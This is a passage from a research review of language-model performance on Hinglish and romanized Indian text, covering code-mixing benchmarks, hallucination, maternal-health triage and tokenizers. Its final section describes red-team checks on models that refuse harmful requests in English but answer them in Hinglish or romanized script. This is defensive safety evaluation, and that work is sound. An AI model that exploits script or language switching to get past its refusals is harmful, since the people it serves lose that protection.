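Excluding toxicity, the heavy level averages only about 24%. One published Tamil review from the medium level reads "Foldable type of microphone with mic marrum micro sd card slot", where the only Tamil word is "marrum" ("and"). This may be why accuracy changed so little between levels. It also means *Indi-RomCoM* provides little evidence about prompts that are mostly Hindi or Tamil, such as the banana question.

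The tasks are hard to compare because the mixing differs between them. Accuracy was highest on maths, up to about 80% for Llama-3.1-70B, and lowest on word analogies and toxicity. Scores on product reviews were the most consistent across models. Das and colleagues argue that reasoning tasks hold up better than detection tasks because the explanations give the model context. But maths was also among the least mixed tasks, and word analogies, which they class as reasoning, had some of the lowest accuracy. In the published maths example, the problem is entirely in English and only the worked solution is in Hindi. The task results also leave out the English scores, so readers can't tell whether mixing made a task harder or it was already hard in English.

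Each task has 100 base items, so the margin of error on a single task is up to 10 points. The four translations of an item are not independent, so they reduce this margin less than new items would.

One task may have a scoring error. In the prompt for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 1 means that it does and 0 means that the relation is neutral. The paper's description of the data reverses these codes. In the published example, the first sentence says some pilots were in a general's office, the second says they had a good time there, and the correct label is given as 1. The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so the labels seem to use the reversed codes. If so, a model that followed the prompt would be marked wrong for correct answers. This would lower the English scores too, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap.

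### Replies that drift into English

In pilot tests without the instruction to match the user's language, every model replied in English. With the instruction, the three Indian models switched to English least often. Models that switched less often were not always more accurate. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, replied in English 16.5% of the time and got 33% of the heavily mixed items right, while Llama-3.1-8B replied in English 99.7% of the time and got 48% right.

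The rates of drift are probably too high, because a reply counts as English if more than 70% of its words are English. In four of the seven tasks, at most a fifth of the replaceable words in the prompts had been replaced, so a model that copied the prompt's mixture exactly would still count as having drifted. Elsewhere the paper instead counts a reply as English if more than 70% of its tokens consist of basic Latin characters, which is true of nearly all romanized text. If this rule produced the rates above 97%, they show only that the models replied in Latin letters.

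Das and colleagues also trained two small Llama models on mixed examples, and both then gave exactly the right output about 86% of the time. The smaller one, with 3 billion parameters, got 98.5% on maths, which is hard to believe for a model of its size. Each problem exists in several languages, and Das and colleagues don't say whether they kept all versions of a problem together when they split the data into training and test sets, so the model may have learned the answers to test problems from other versions in its training data.

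### The toxicity task

Most models scored below 50% on toxicity. Das and colleagues call this a critical safety gap and conclude that models trained on English safety data have difficulty detecting harm in mixed language. There are two reasons to doubt this.

It is unclear whether the toxic text was mixed. According to the paper's appendix, only the label and the explanation were mixed, not the toxic input. But a published example is an insult mostly in romanized Hindi. If the appendix is right, the models received unmixed text, and the figures of 81% to 98% for replaced words describe the expected output.

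Second, the toxic and harmless items are balanced, according to the paper, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores well below that has some problem besides failing to notice toxicity. It may be refusing to answer, or giving a correct label in a form that the scoring program rejects. The program requires an exact match, so it could mark "toxic" wrong if it expected a Hindi word.

The tests of guard models on matched Bengali prompts are better evidence about filters, because they report misses and false alarms separately.

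### Facts, maths and misconceptions

*CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) comes closer to testing factual knowledge. It uses mixed versions of MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. It also uses GSM8K, the source of *Indi-RomCoM*'s maths problems. GPT-4 Turbo made the mixed versions by swapping words between matching English and Hindi sentences. The table shows accuracy in English and in the Hindi–English mixture.

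| Model | Exam questions | Maths | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6 → 82.1 | 92.5 → 89.6 | 81.8 → 78.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2 → 74.6 | 93.9 → 90.5 | 70.9 → 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6 → 56.9 | 80.2 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 42.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 75.5 → 59.7 | 87.3 → 82.2 | 73.9 → 58.5 |

The stronger models lost 3 to 5 points on every task. Mixtral lost about 15 points on both sets of factual questions but only 5 on maths, so mixing hurt its recall more than its reasoning. Losses also depended on the language. On the exam questions, GPT-4o scored 78.3% with Bengali and 70.8% with Tamil.

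The English exam questions were a separate random sample, so the comparison is only partly matched. GPT-4o's drop of 3.5 points on them is barely larger than the margin of error of about 3.2. According to Das and colleagues, the Indian words were in native script, so these results may not hold for Hinglish as people type it. A multiple-choice test also can't measure how often a model makes something up, because the test supplies the possible answers.

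In Yang and Chai's study, Llama 3 70B scored 90.5% on maths problems in mixed language, while a later model of the same size scored only about 80% in *Indi-RomCoM*. This suggests that something other than language lowered the *Indi-RomCoM* scores. The two studies used different prompts and languages, and Yang and Chai gave each model a worked example.

A second benchmark with the same name, *CodeMixBench* (2025), has models write program code from instructions in Hinglish and two other language mixtures. It tests reasoning and instruction-following, and the facts models need are about programming.

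### Questions to a database

*IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026; earlier called *IndicDB*) tests whether models can turn questions about Indian government data into database queries. One Hinglish question begins "Chhattisgarh mein kaunse districts ne saal 1970 mein...". The model doesn't have to remember the answers, which are in the database, but it must understand the question, match its words to English table names and write a correct query.

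In the main test, four models answered the same 1,737 questions in English, Hinglish and five Indian languages in their native scripts. Average accuracy was 64.6% in English and 58.3% in Hinglish, a drop of 6.3 points. All five native-script languages had larger drops, including 9.1 points for Hindi and 12.8 for Telugu. These results are from the current version of the benchmark, although Das and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence of sharp drops in Hinglish.

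Dawar and colleagues suggest that the English words in Hinglish, about 47% of the total, match the English table names directly. This is less convincing when their results are averaged by type of prompt.

| What the model received | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and database structure | 59.8% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| The same, plus notes on relevant tables and values | 70.8% | 59.6% | 64.9% |
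| Notes and a step-by-step method | 63.3% | 58.6% | 61.9% |

Without notes, the models scored about the same on Hinglish and Hindi questions. They scored higher on Hinglish only with the notes, which a program wrote separately for each version of a question. If the English words helped the models find the right tables, Hinglish should have had its biggest advantage without notes. Perhaps the program understood the Hinglish questions better than the Hindi ones.

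Some of the gap between English and Hinglish comes from bad translations. Native speakers checked a random sample of 200 Hinglish questions and found that 4% differed in meaning from the English. If the models failed every such question, accuracy would fall by 0.04 × 64.6 ≈ 2.6 points, less than half the gap.

Newer models still score lower in Hinglish than in English. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.8% in English and 46.0% in Hinglish, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.2% and 47.5%. Both models are smaller than OpenAI's best, and the size of each gap is quite uncertain with 500 questions.

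### Invented answers

A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up or that its source doesn't support. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) is the most direct study of hallucination in Hinglish. Singh gave three small models a passage and a question about it, which tests whether their answers follow the passage, not whether they remember facts. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer.

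| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

Singh concludes that the models hallucinate far more in Hindi and Hinglish than in English, and that mixing the languages adds little to the problem. But the answers were scored by word overlap, which could have produced much of this gap. If the reference answer is "दिल्ली" and the model replies "Delhi", the two share no words, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination. The instructions were in English, which may well have encouraged English replies. Singh acknowledges that the scoring can penalise correct answers but expects the effect to be similar in English, Hindi and Hinglish. That seems unlikely, because in English the reply and the reference are normally in the same language.

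The comparison between Hindi and Hinglish is limited too. Qwen and Mistral gave almost no faithful answers in Hindi, so mixing in English could hardly have made them worse. Only Llama's result is informative. Singh made the Hinglish by replacing up to 40% of the content words in Hindi passages with English words from a dictionary, and seems to have left the rest in Devanagari. At least 1,052 of the 2,242 Hindi questions had no English version.

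Singh mainly aimed to detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity, using a simple classifier. A classifier trained on Hindi and tested on Hinglish scored between 0.94 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on English scored between 0.88 and 0.94. However, if the labels partly reflect the language of the model's answers, the classifier may have learned to detect English replies instead of hallucinations.

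Automatic scoring can also be too lenient. When Sharma and colleagues asked models to rewrite English text in romanized Telugu, a program that compares meanings gave Qwen3.5-35B a perfect 1.0 for returning the English unchanged, while the model's actual romanized Telugu averaged only 0.67. Content and language need separate scores here too, because scoring by word overlap would reject correct answers in the wrong language, and scoring by meaning would miss that the model had ignored the instruction.

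### Questions written in Hinglish

IndQA, OpenAI's set of questions on Indian culture, is the best match for what people might ask in Hinglish. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, or about 190 per language if they are evenly spread. Experts wrote the questions directly in each language, on subjects such as food, law, literature and sport. The questions test knowledge and reasoning together. A model grades each answer against a list of points that the experts say it should include or avoid, which suits long answers better than measuring word overlap.

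IndQA's scores can't show whether Hinglish makes answers less accurate, because each language has different questions. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages for this reason. It also kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, which partly explains low scores. The newest model in the results from its 2025 announcement is GPT-5, which is several generations old.

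But each question comes with an English translation, so a tester with access to the set could ask the Hinglish questions in both Hinglish and English and grade the answers against the same points. Comparing the two scores would give much better evidence of whether answers stay correct than either score alone.

No published study seems to have done this or measured how often current frontier models invent facts in romanized Hinglish. There also seems to be no research on fact-checking in Hinglish. *Script Gap* reports the nearest result from real use: models did up to 24 points worse at sorting health messages by urgency when the text was romanized, but that task depends on judgement as well as knowledge.

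A simple test would take questions that a model answers correctly every time in English and ask them in Devanagari, romanized Hindi and Hinglish, accepting a correct answer in any language or script. A wrong answer would suggest that the written form of the question caused the error. The test should also include questions with no true answer, such as "Premchand ka novel 'Neela Samosa' kis saal mein aaya?" ("What year did Premchand's novel *Neela Samosa* come out?"). Premchand was a famous Hindi novelist, but he wrote no such book. If a model answers that the book doesn't exist when asked in English but gives a year when asked in Hinglish, it has invented a fact because of how the user typed the question.

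## Sorting maternal health messages by urgency

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. *Script Gap* (Khullar and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) tested whether language models triage messages from pregnant women, mothers and caregivers as well when they are written in Latin letters as in native scripts. Its main test uses messages that patients sent to a health service, so the spelling is real, but the romanized and native-script messages are not matched.

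### Real messages and three labels

Khullar and colleagues drew 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations on a WhatsApp service for maternal and newborn care. The messages are in English, Nepali and five Indian languages (Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi and Punjabi). In this corpus, 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanized. The overall share was 56%, presumably lower because it includes English messages.

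Each message has one of three correct labels:

- **Emergency:** it describes, or could plausibly describe, a symptom that needs urgent care, such as bleeding or a baby who has stopped feeding.
- **Non-emergency:** it is clearly not urgent, such as a question about diet, teething or vaccination dates.
- **Insufficient information:** it is too vague to classify.

If a message could be either an emergency or too vague, annotators and models had to choose "emergency".

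Clinicians don't always agree on which messages are emergencies. Noora Health, a non-profit that runs a similar WhatsApp service in India, had two clinicians independently label 769 messages as emergencies or not. They agreed on 83% (a kappa of 0.63), as Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*. A model may therefore be right when it disagrees with the official label.

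*Script Gap* uses two measures. Emergency recall is the share of true emergencies that the model labels as emergencies. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, weighting each by the number of messages that belong under it. If most messages are routine questions, weighted F1 mostly measures how well the model handles them.

### Results by model and language

The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, from an earlier version of the paper. The first figure in each cell is for native script and the second is for Latin letters.

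| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.8 → 81.6 | 80.0 → 77.5 | 80.0 → 74.9 | 82.1 → 77.1 | 75.2 → 71.8 |
| Punjabi | 81.2 → 77.1 | 85.2 → 71.8 | 80.5 → 70.0 | 85.2 → 69.2 | 80.5 → 66.5 |
| Telugu | 82.9 → 71.5 | 81.4 → 67.6 | 73.6 → 65.3 | 82.1 → 58.2 | 77.9 → 65.0 |
| Nepali | 83.1 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 62.1 | 79.2 → 59.8 | 75.2 → 63.2 | 67.2 → 48.3 |
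| Marathi | 78.6 → 61.4 | 79.4 → 63.3 | 73.0 → 63.3 | 79.0 → 53.0 | 74.2 → 57.8 |
| Kannada | 83.7 → 65.4 | 75.4 → 68.7 | 78.6 → 69.7 | 83.7 → 57.3 | 77.8 → 54.0 |

The models scored higher on native script than on Latin letters in all 30 comparisons. The average gap is about 4 points in Hindi, 12 in Punjabi and 14 to 17 in the other four languages. The revised version reports a largest gap of 24 points. The models scored between 76.5 and 82.4 on English and about as well on native-script Hindi, so the language itself does not explain their lower scores on Hindi in Latin letters.

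But people who type in Latin letters may write about different things, or write more briefly. In one native-script message from the paper, the writer asks when children should get vaccinated. A comparable romanized message reads "Tika kb lgega isko" ("When will this one get the vaccine?"), without saying who "this one" is. That could be harder for a model to interpret in any script.

Khullar and colleagues also compared native-script and romanized versions of the same questions to hold the medical content constant. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Scores were 5.4 points lower on average for the romanized versions, which is the best evidence in the study that Latin letters themselves cause errors. This drop is smaller than the 8.6-point gap on real messages, perhaps because some of that gap came from differences in content, or because romanized text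 written for a test has more regular spelling than patients' messages.

*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) found that HealthBench marked down a reproductive-health chatbot for answers that were valid in India, such as ones based on Indian laws or prices, because the scoring guide assumed American laws and prices. This bias matters less when comparing scripts, since it should affect both versions of a question about equally.

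### Which messages got the wrong label

Despite the fall in F1, the top four models missed only slightly more emergencies in Latin letters than in native script. Their average emergency recall was 66.8% in native script and 65.4% in Latin letters, so out of 1,000 emergencies they would miss 332 in native script and 346 in Latin letters. Missing about a third of emergencies in either script is a much bigger problem than the difference of 14.

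Romanization mainly worsened the labelling of routine questions. The models labelled 12.8% of these "insufficient information" in native script and 25.2% in Latin letters. This change alone could produce most of the gap in F1, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100 messages contain 20 emergencies, 70 routine questions and 10 messages that really are too vague, and that the model labels the emergencies and the vague messages equally well in both scripts.

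| True label | Labelled emergency | Labelled non-emergency | Labelled insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (20) | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Non-emergency (70), native script | 7 | 54 | 9 |
| Non-emergency (70), romanized | 7 | 45 | 18 |
| Insufficient information (10) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Emergency recall is 65% (13 of 20) in both scripts. In native script, the F1 scores for the three labels are 0.62, 0.83 and 0.43, so the weighted F1 is 0.2 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.43 ≈ 0.75. In Latin letters, the scores are 0.62, 0.74 and 0.32, and the weighted F1 is about 0.68. Weighted F1 is 7 points lower in Latin letters, although the model misses no more emergencies than in native script.

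The earlier version of the paper shows the same pattern with different figures. The rate of missed emergencies rose from 6.5% in native script to 7.7% in Latin letters, while wrong use of "insufficient information" rose from 11% to 20%. A miss rate of 7% doesn't fit with a recall of 65%, so misses were probably counted differently in the two versions. In both, the rate of missed emergencies differs by only 1 or 2 points between the scripts.

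The harm from a wrong "insufficient information" label depends on what the service does next. If it asks the user for more detail, someone with a question about diet loses a little time. If a nurse has to read every such message, twice as many routine questions join the queue, which could delay urgent messages. An emergency wrongly labelled "insufficient information" may still get a follow-up question, whereas one labelled "non-emergency" probably won't, but both count equally as misses when recall is calculated.

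The instructions to the models may have encouraged the error. Their definition of "insufficient information" includes "vague, incomplete, or poorly written messages" that might hint at symptoms, and a model could easily treat "kb" for "kab" ("when") as poor writing. A later line rules out penalising informal or ungrammatical messages, but only if a symptom match is still possible, so it doesn't cover a question about vaccination dates. This would explain why the error affected routine questions but mostly not emergencies. Rerunning the test without the words "poorly written" would be an easy way to check.

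### Misread messages and wrong decisions

A model can mislabel a message because it misread the text, or because it read the text correctly but chose the wrong label. The remedies differ, so Khullar and colleagues tried to separate the two causes.

They first looked at the short explanation each model gave with its label. Claude's explanation correctly described "Tika kb lgega isko" as a question about vaccination timing that mentioned no symptoms. The study's definitions make such a message a non-emergency, but Claude labelled it "insufficient information". GPT-4o did the same with a romanized question about what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy.

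These explanations are suggestive, but the models had to give the label before the explanation. Unless a model reasons before answering, the label is already fixed when it writes the paraphrase. A correct paraphrase therefore shows that the model could interpret the message, but not that it based the label on that interpretation.

The revised study adds a more systematic check, in which a judge model assessed whether the triage model had understood each romanized message. Among the messages judged to be understood, a penalty of about 4 points remained. The overall gap was 8.6 points, which suggests that roughly half of it comes from misunderstanding messages and the rest from misjudging the urgency of messages the model understood.

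That split is rough because the judge agreed with a human less often in Telugu than in Hindi. If the judge passed some Telugu messages that the model had misread, part of the remaining 4 points is also due to comprehension failure. Jagga and colleagues cite *Script Gap* as placing the failure in the final classification rather than in comprehension, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

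Comprehension is also the most likely reason that performance fell more in Telugu than in Hindi. Sharma and colleagues report that public text collections contain far more romanized Hindi than romanized Telugu or Kannada. In their rewriting test, native speakers gave Qwen3.5-35B's romanized text an average of 8.3 out of 12 in Hindi, 4.1 in Telugu and 2.9 in Kannada. In *Script Gap*, an older Qwen model lost 5 points in Hindi, 24 in Telugu and 26 in Kannada. The languages rank in the same order in both tests, but the comparison is rough because Sharma and colleagues had only one rater per language and deliberately picked many faulty responses.

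English words seem to help models classify romanized messages. The top five models averaged an F1 of 80.3 on romanized messages that also contained another language, usually English, and 70.4 on those that didn't. A patient who types "bleeding" or "fever" gives the model a standard spelling of the most important word. However, the two sets of messages were not matched. If Hindi speakers mix in English more often than Telugu speakers do, some of the 10-point difference is due to differences between Hindi and Telugu.

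Another of the study's diagnostics is less convincing. Khullar and colleagues measured how uncertain two open models were about each next token in a message. GPT-OSS-20B's average uncertainty was 3.6 bits in native script and 5.6 in Latin letters, which they take as a sign that romanized text confuses models. But the figure for English, which does not confuse models, was 4.9, also well above native script. The measure probably depends on how the text splits into tokens. In the Bengali tests of *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B used about three times as many tokens per character in native script as in Latin letters. When a word is split into many small pieces, most of the later ones are easy to predict, which lowers the average.

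### Converting the messages or rechecking them

If Latin letters cause the errors, converting the messages before triage might reduce them. In the earlier version of the paper, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o do this in two ways and measured the effect on F1.

| Messages | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Romanized, as typed | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| Romanized, translated into English | 77.5 | 76.0 |
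| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 76.4 |
| Native script, as typed | 81.3 | 77.6 |

Converting the messages to native script closed about three quarters of the gap for both models. Translating them into English closed less of it, perhaps because translation changes the wording as well as the letters.

Converting every romanized message to native script could be dangerous, even though the evidence above favors it. In the revised study, GPT-4o's emergency recall fell from 64.3% to 51.7% when all romanized messages were converted, which means it would miss 126 more out of every 1,000 emergencies.

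Both results can be true, because F1 can rise while recall falls. Suppose, in the invented example, conversion corrects the model's labels for nine routine questions but makes it miss three more emergencies, labelling two "non-emergency" and one "insufficient information". Weighted F1 rises from 0.68 to 0.72, and emergency recall falls from 65% to 50%. A team that chose its repair by F1 would pick the conversion. This is only a possible explanation, because the two versions of the study may also differ in other ways.

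Conversion could hide an emergency if it turns an abbreviated symptom into the wrong word. The model would then receive a correctly spelled sentence about something else, with no sign of the error.

Khullar and colleagues instead recheck only the messages about which the model is uncertain. This raised GPT-4o's emergency recall on romanized text to 69.3%, or 50 more emergencies caught per 1,000 than with no repair. Uncertain cases are probably more common in Latin letters, since all five models gave the same label to 60% of native-script messages but only 52% of romanized ones. But rechecking cannot help when a model is confidently wrong, and almost a third of emergencies still got the wrong label.

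The conversion method also matters. *5-Dialects-BN* romanized Bengali dialect text by fixed rules, then reversed the rules to restore the native script. Only 2% to 14% of the restored texts matched the originals exactly, and using the restored text recovered almost none of the lost performance. The paper concludes that romanization destroys information. However, GPT-4o can use context, which letter-by-letter rules can't, and this may be why its conversions raised F1 in *Script Gap*.

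### Written rules for emergencies

Noora Health's deployed system does what *Script Gap* warns about. It receives messages in seven languages, mostly in Latin letters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash translates every one into English. In the first version of the system, the model then used a list of danger signs to decide whether the message was an emergency.

In the new version, the model picks out symptoms from the translated message using a fixed vocabulary, in which clinicians have mapped 745 ways of describing a problem to 184 standard symptoms. For example, "bachcha move nahi kar raha" ("the baby isn't moving") maps to "reduced fetal movement". A conventional program then applies 231 rules written by clinicians to decide how urgent the message is. Reduced movement is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first, when a mother would not yet expect to feel the baby.

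Jagga and colleagues compared the systems on 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies. The F1 here is for emergencies only.

| System | Emergency recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, with a list of danger signs | 56.5% | 60.6 |
| Model decides, with the clinicians' rules | 83.7% | 68.9 |
| Model extracts symptoms, program applies the rules | 81.0% | 70.2 |

The accuracy gain came from the written rules. Taking the decision away from the model did not measurably improve accuracy, since the difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. It does let clinicians trace each mistake to a bad translation, a missed symptom or a missing rule, and correct a rule without retesting the whole system. They have added 48 rules since the launch.

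Giving the same model better rules raised recall by about 27 points, far more than the 1.4-point difference between scripts in *Script Gap*. For a service that wants to miss fewer emergencies, writing down how its clinicians decide is probably the better place to start. But all the systems in this comparison worked from the same English translations, so the results don't show how many emergencies are missed because of translation.

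Since its launch, the system has flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages as emergencies. Jagga and colleagues report that 17.8% were false alarms, with no increase in missed emergencies. Both findings rely on nurses correcting wrong labels as they work, and are probably too favourable. The recall and F1 in the table imply that about 38% of flags in the test set were wrong, and the share should be even higher in ordinary traffic if emergencies are rarer there. Jagga and colleagues used clinicians' labels for the test because, they say, nurses under time pressure can make mistakes when correcting labels.

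### The estimate of two million errors

*Script Gap* is best known for its estimate that romanization could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at one organisation. The calculation multiplies the number of people the organisation reaches by the share of messages in Latin letters and by the average gap in F1:

41 million × 56% × 8.6% ≈ 1.97 million

This estimate assumes that each of the 41 million people sends exactly one message, a model triages all of them, and no nurse corrects the labels. The number of people an organisation reaches can differ greatly from the number of messages it receives. Noora Health's service gets about 50,000 medical questions a month, or 600,000 a year. With the same percentages, a service of that size would make about 29,000 extra errors a year.

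The calculation also equates a gap of 8.6 points in F1 with 8.6 extra errors per 100 messages, but F1 is not an error rate. In the invented example, F1 fell by 7 points while the number of errors rose by 9 per 100. The calculation also attributes the whole gap to Latin letters. With the 5.4-point drop from the matched HealthBench questions, the estimate would be about 1.2 million.

Most of these errors would be routine questions labelled "insufficient information". If a fifth of messages were emergencies, the 1.4-point difference in recall would add 41 million × 56% × 20% × 1.4% ≈ 64,000 missed emergencies, about 3% of the headline figure. That is still a serious number, but it also assumes one message per person, and the difference in recall could easily be chance.

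### Other tests on health questions

No other published health evaluation seems to compare the same Indian-language messages in native script and in Latin letters. Some include messages in both scripts but don't separate them by script. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (2024) evaluated models on patients' questions to a WhatsApp chatbot about cataract surgery. It classed each romanized or mixed question as English or non-English by the language of its grammar, so it groups romanized Hindi questions with those in Devanagari.

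*Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on Latin-letter text. It used 4,161 questions, nearly all in romanized Hindi or Hinglish, from a chatbot trial with women in Mumbai's informal settlements. Models had to sort each question into one of 8 topics and one of 40 subtopics. GPT-5 chose the right topic for 89% of the questions, and got both topic and subtopic right for 68%. Sarvam-M, an Indian model whose parameters are free to download, scored 87% and 65%. Airavata, an older and smaller Indian model, got both right for only 23%.

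Language may not explain all of these errors, because the models received only the names of the topics, while the human annotators had detailed definitions. There is also no English version of the questions, so it is unknown how well the models would have done on the same task in English.

Many of the individual mistakes involve euphemisms. "Safaiya kaise karwate hain?" literally means "How do people get cleaning done?", but here it means "How is an abortion done?" GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified it correctly, but the other four models in the error analysis did not. Translating messages before triage could lose the intended meaning of such questions, and even perfect conversion to Devanagari would leave the euphemism in place.

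Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, tested emergency triage for a service in English, Hindi and Assamese. Their chatbot caught 78 of 90 emergencies (86.7%) and raised false alarms on 9 of 60 other questions. It caught 96% of the cases that needed immediate care but 78% of those that needed care the same day. These results are not comparable with the recall of about 65% in *Script Gap*, because Jha, Jain and colleagues generated their questions from expert-written patient profiles and did not report results by script.

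The chatbot sent an emergency message in reply to only four of 781 real questions from users, and experts judged all four correct. But the experts reviewed only the 17 questions that triggered a fixed reply, so they could not have found any emergencies the chatbot missed among the other 764. One of the 17 was a vague description of pain that might have been a crisis, and the chatbot refused it as off topic.

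The same study found that a woman who described her symptoms in Hindi could get the right label and then a warning she couldn't read, because the emergency messages were fixed texts in English. A triage score would not show this problem. Jha and colleagues plan to prepare the messages in each language. For users who type in Latin letters, the service will also have to choose a script for its replies, since some Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters may not read Devanagari easily.

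The chatbot also has fixed replies for mental-health crises and domestic violence, but the results don't include separate figures for either. No published test of crisis support seems to use matched messages in native script and Latin letters, so how often models miss suicidal ideation in romanized text remains unmeasured.

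## Finding the cause of a failure and choosing a repair

When a model answers a harmful Hinglish request that it refuses in English, it may have misinterpreted the request, failed to detect the harm in it, or detected the harm and answered anyway. Each fault needs a different repair, and the wrong repair can make the model less safe.

### Four checks

The tester starts with the matched requests that the model refuses in English but answers harmfully in another written form. Each check below uses a new conversation, so one answer can't influence the next.

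1. Ask the model to translate the message into English without answering it. A bilingual speaker compares the translation with the original request.
2. Ask the model whether a full answer to the message would help someone cause harm, yes or no.
3. Send the message alone several times, as a user would, and count the refusals.
4. Run the guard model on the message and on each reply.

The tester should run the same checks on the English version and on matched harmless messages, because a model that answers "yes" to everything would pass the second check on harmful requests. If the model refuses to translate a request, it has probably understood at least part of it, so the refusal should not count as a mistranslation.

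| Translates correctly | Recognises harm | Refuses | Filter flags it | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Either | Comprehension |
| Yes | No | No | Either | Recognising harm in this written form |
| Yes | Yes | No | Either | Refusal training |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The filter |
| No | Either | Yes | Either | Refusing text it can't read |

The last pattern looks safe, but the model will probably refuse harmless messages in that form too.

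The tester should also count how often each pattern occurs. Suppose a model refuses 200 harmful requests in English but answers 40 of them harmfully in Hinglish. Asked to translate and judge those 40, it mistranslates 6, translates 10 correctly but calls them harmless, and translates the other 24 correctly and recognises them as harmful. The main fault seems to be that it fails to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. The tester should also check its translations of the 160 requests it handled safely. If it mistranslates 24 of these, the rate is 15% in both groups. Mistranslation would then be no more common among the failures, and it may not explain even the 6 failures where it occurred.

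Some evidence supports checking recognition and refusal separately. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently, and that a model has to identify harm before it refuses. But these checks don't prove what caused a failure, because a model that translates a message correctly when asked may understand the same message less well when answering it.

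A stronger test changes one thing and measures the effect on refusals. A bilingual speaker can convert the failing romanized prompts to native script by hand, without changing any words. If the refusals return, the Latin letters caused the failure. The result also sets an upper limit on what conversion software could achieve. Otherwise, if the refusals don't return, the tester can replace the English words with Hindi ones, or translate the whole request into English, and see which change restores them.

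### Tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Most start from bytes, the basic units of computer storage, and merge sequences that appeared often in the text used to build the tokenizer. "Where is my book?" is 17 bytes. The same question in Hindi is 23 bytes in Latin letters ("meri kitaab kahaan hai?") and 49 in Devanagari, because each Devanagari character takes three.

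The number of tokens depends on how many of these bytes the tokenizer can merge. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer averages about one Devanagari character per token, so the Devanagari question would take about 16 tokens. They also found that 10,000 Hindi strings romanized by people needed 40% as many tokens as the same strings in native script, which would be 6 or 7 for this question. These are estimates from averages, but a tester can get exact counts from OpenAI's free tokenizer library.

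The table gives the number of tokens in romanized text divided by the number in native script. Above 1, the romanized version is longer.

| Tokenizer | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Romanization therefore increases the token count only with some tokenizers, mainly those designed for Indian scripts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own tokenizer, which needs 2.31 tokens per Tamil word in native script and 5.96 when the word is romanized by fixed rules. Casual typing may give different counts, since Arimbur and colleagues used strings from Wikipedia.

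How often a model has seen a sequence of tokens may matter more than the number of tokens in it. For example, a tokenizer might split "kitaab" into "kit" and "aab", and "kitab" into "kit" and "ab". Both spellings would then take two tokens, but the model may have seen one pair far more often. "Kit" is also an English word with a different meaning.

Token counts don't seem to predict how well a model handles romanized text. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), Pant, Newpane and colleagues trained three small models on the same romanized examples. Gemma-2-2B's tokenizer split words the least, at 2.72 tokens per word, but the model scored worst on every measure. It was also the smallest model and had the least prior training, so tokenization could still have had some effect.

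The evidence that tokenization affects safety is only correlational. According to *IndicJR*, models agreed to romanized tasks less often because of tokenization. If extra tokens were the cause, Sarvam's agreement rate should have changed a great deal, since its tokenizer needs 76% more tokens for romanized Hindi, but the rate hardly changed. This doesn't rule out an effect, because Sarvam also agreed to almost everything in native script and often broke the required format.

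### Training data and internal representation

Gharami and colleagues attribute models' difficulties with romanized text partly to the lack of a large, organised collection of the spellings people really use. Training experiments support this for comprehension. In Pant and colleagues' experiment, 54% to 92% of the models' replies looked like English before training, although the expected answers were in romanized Nepali. After training on 9,000 examples, the models' scores on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from between 10 and 14 to about 30. This is causal evidence that more romanized data improves a model's output, but the experiment didn't test refusals.

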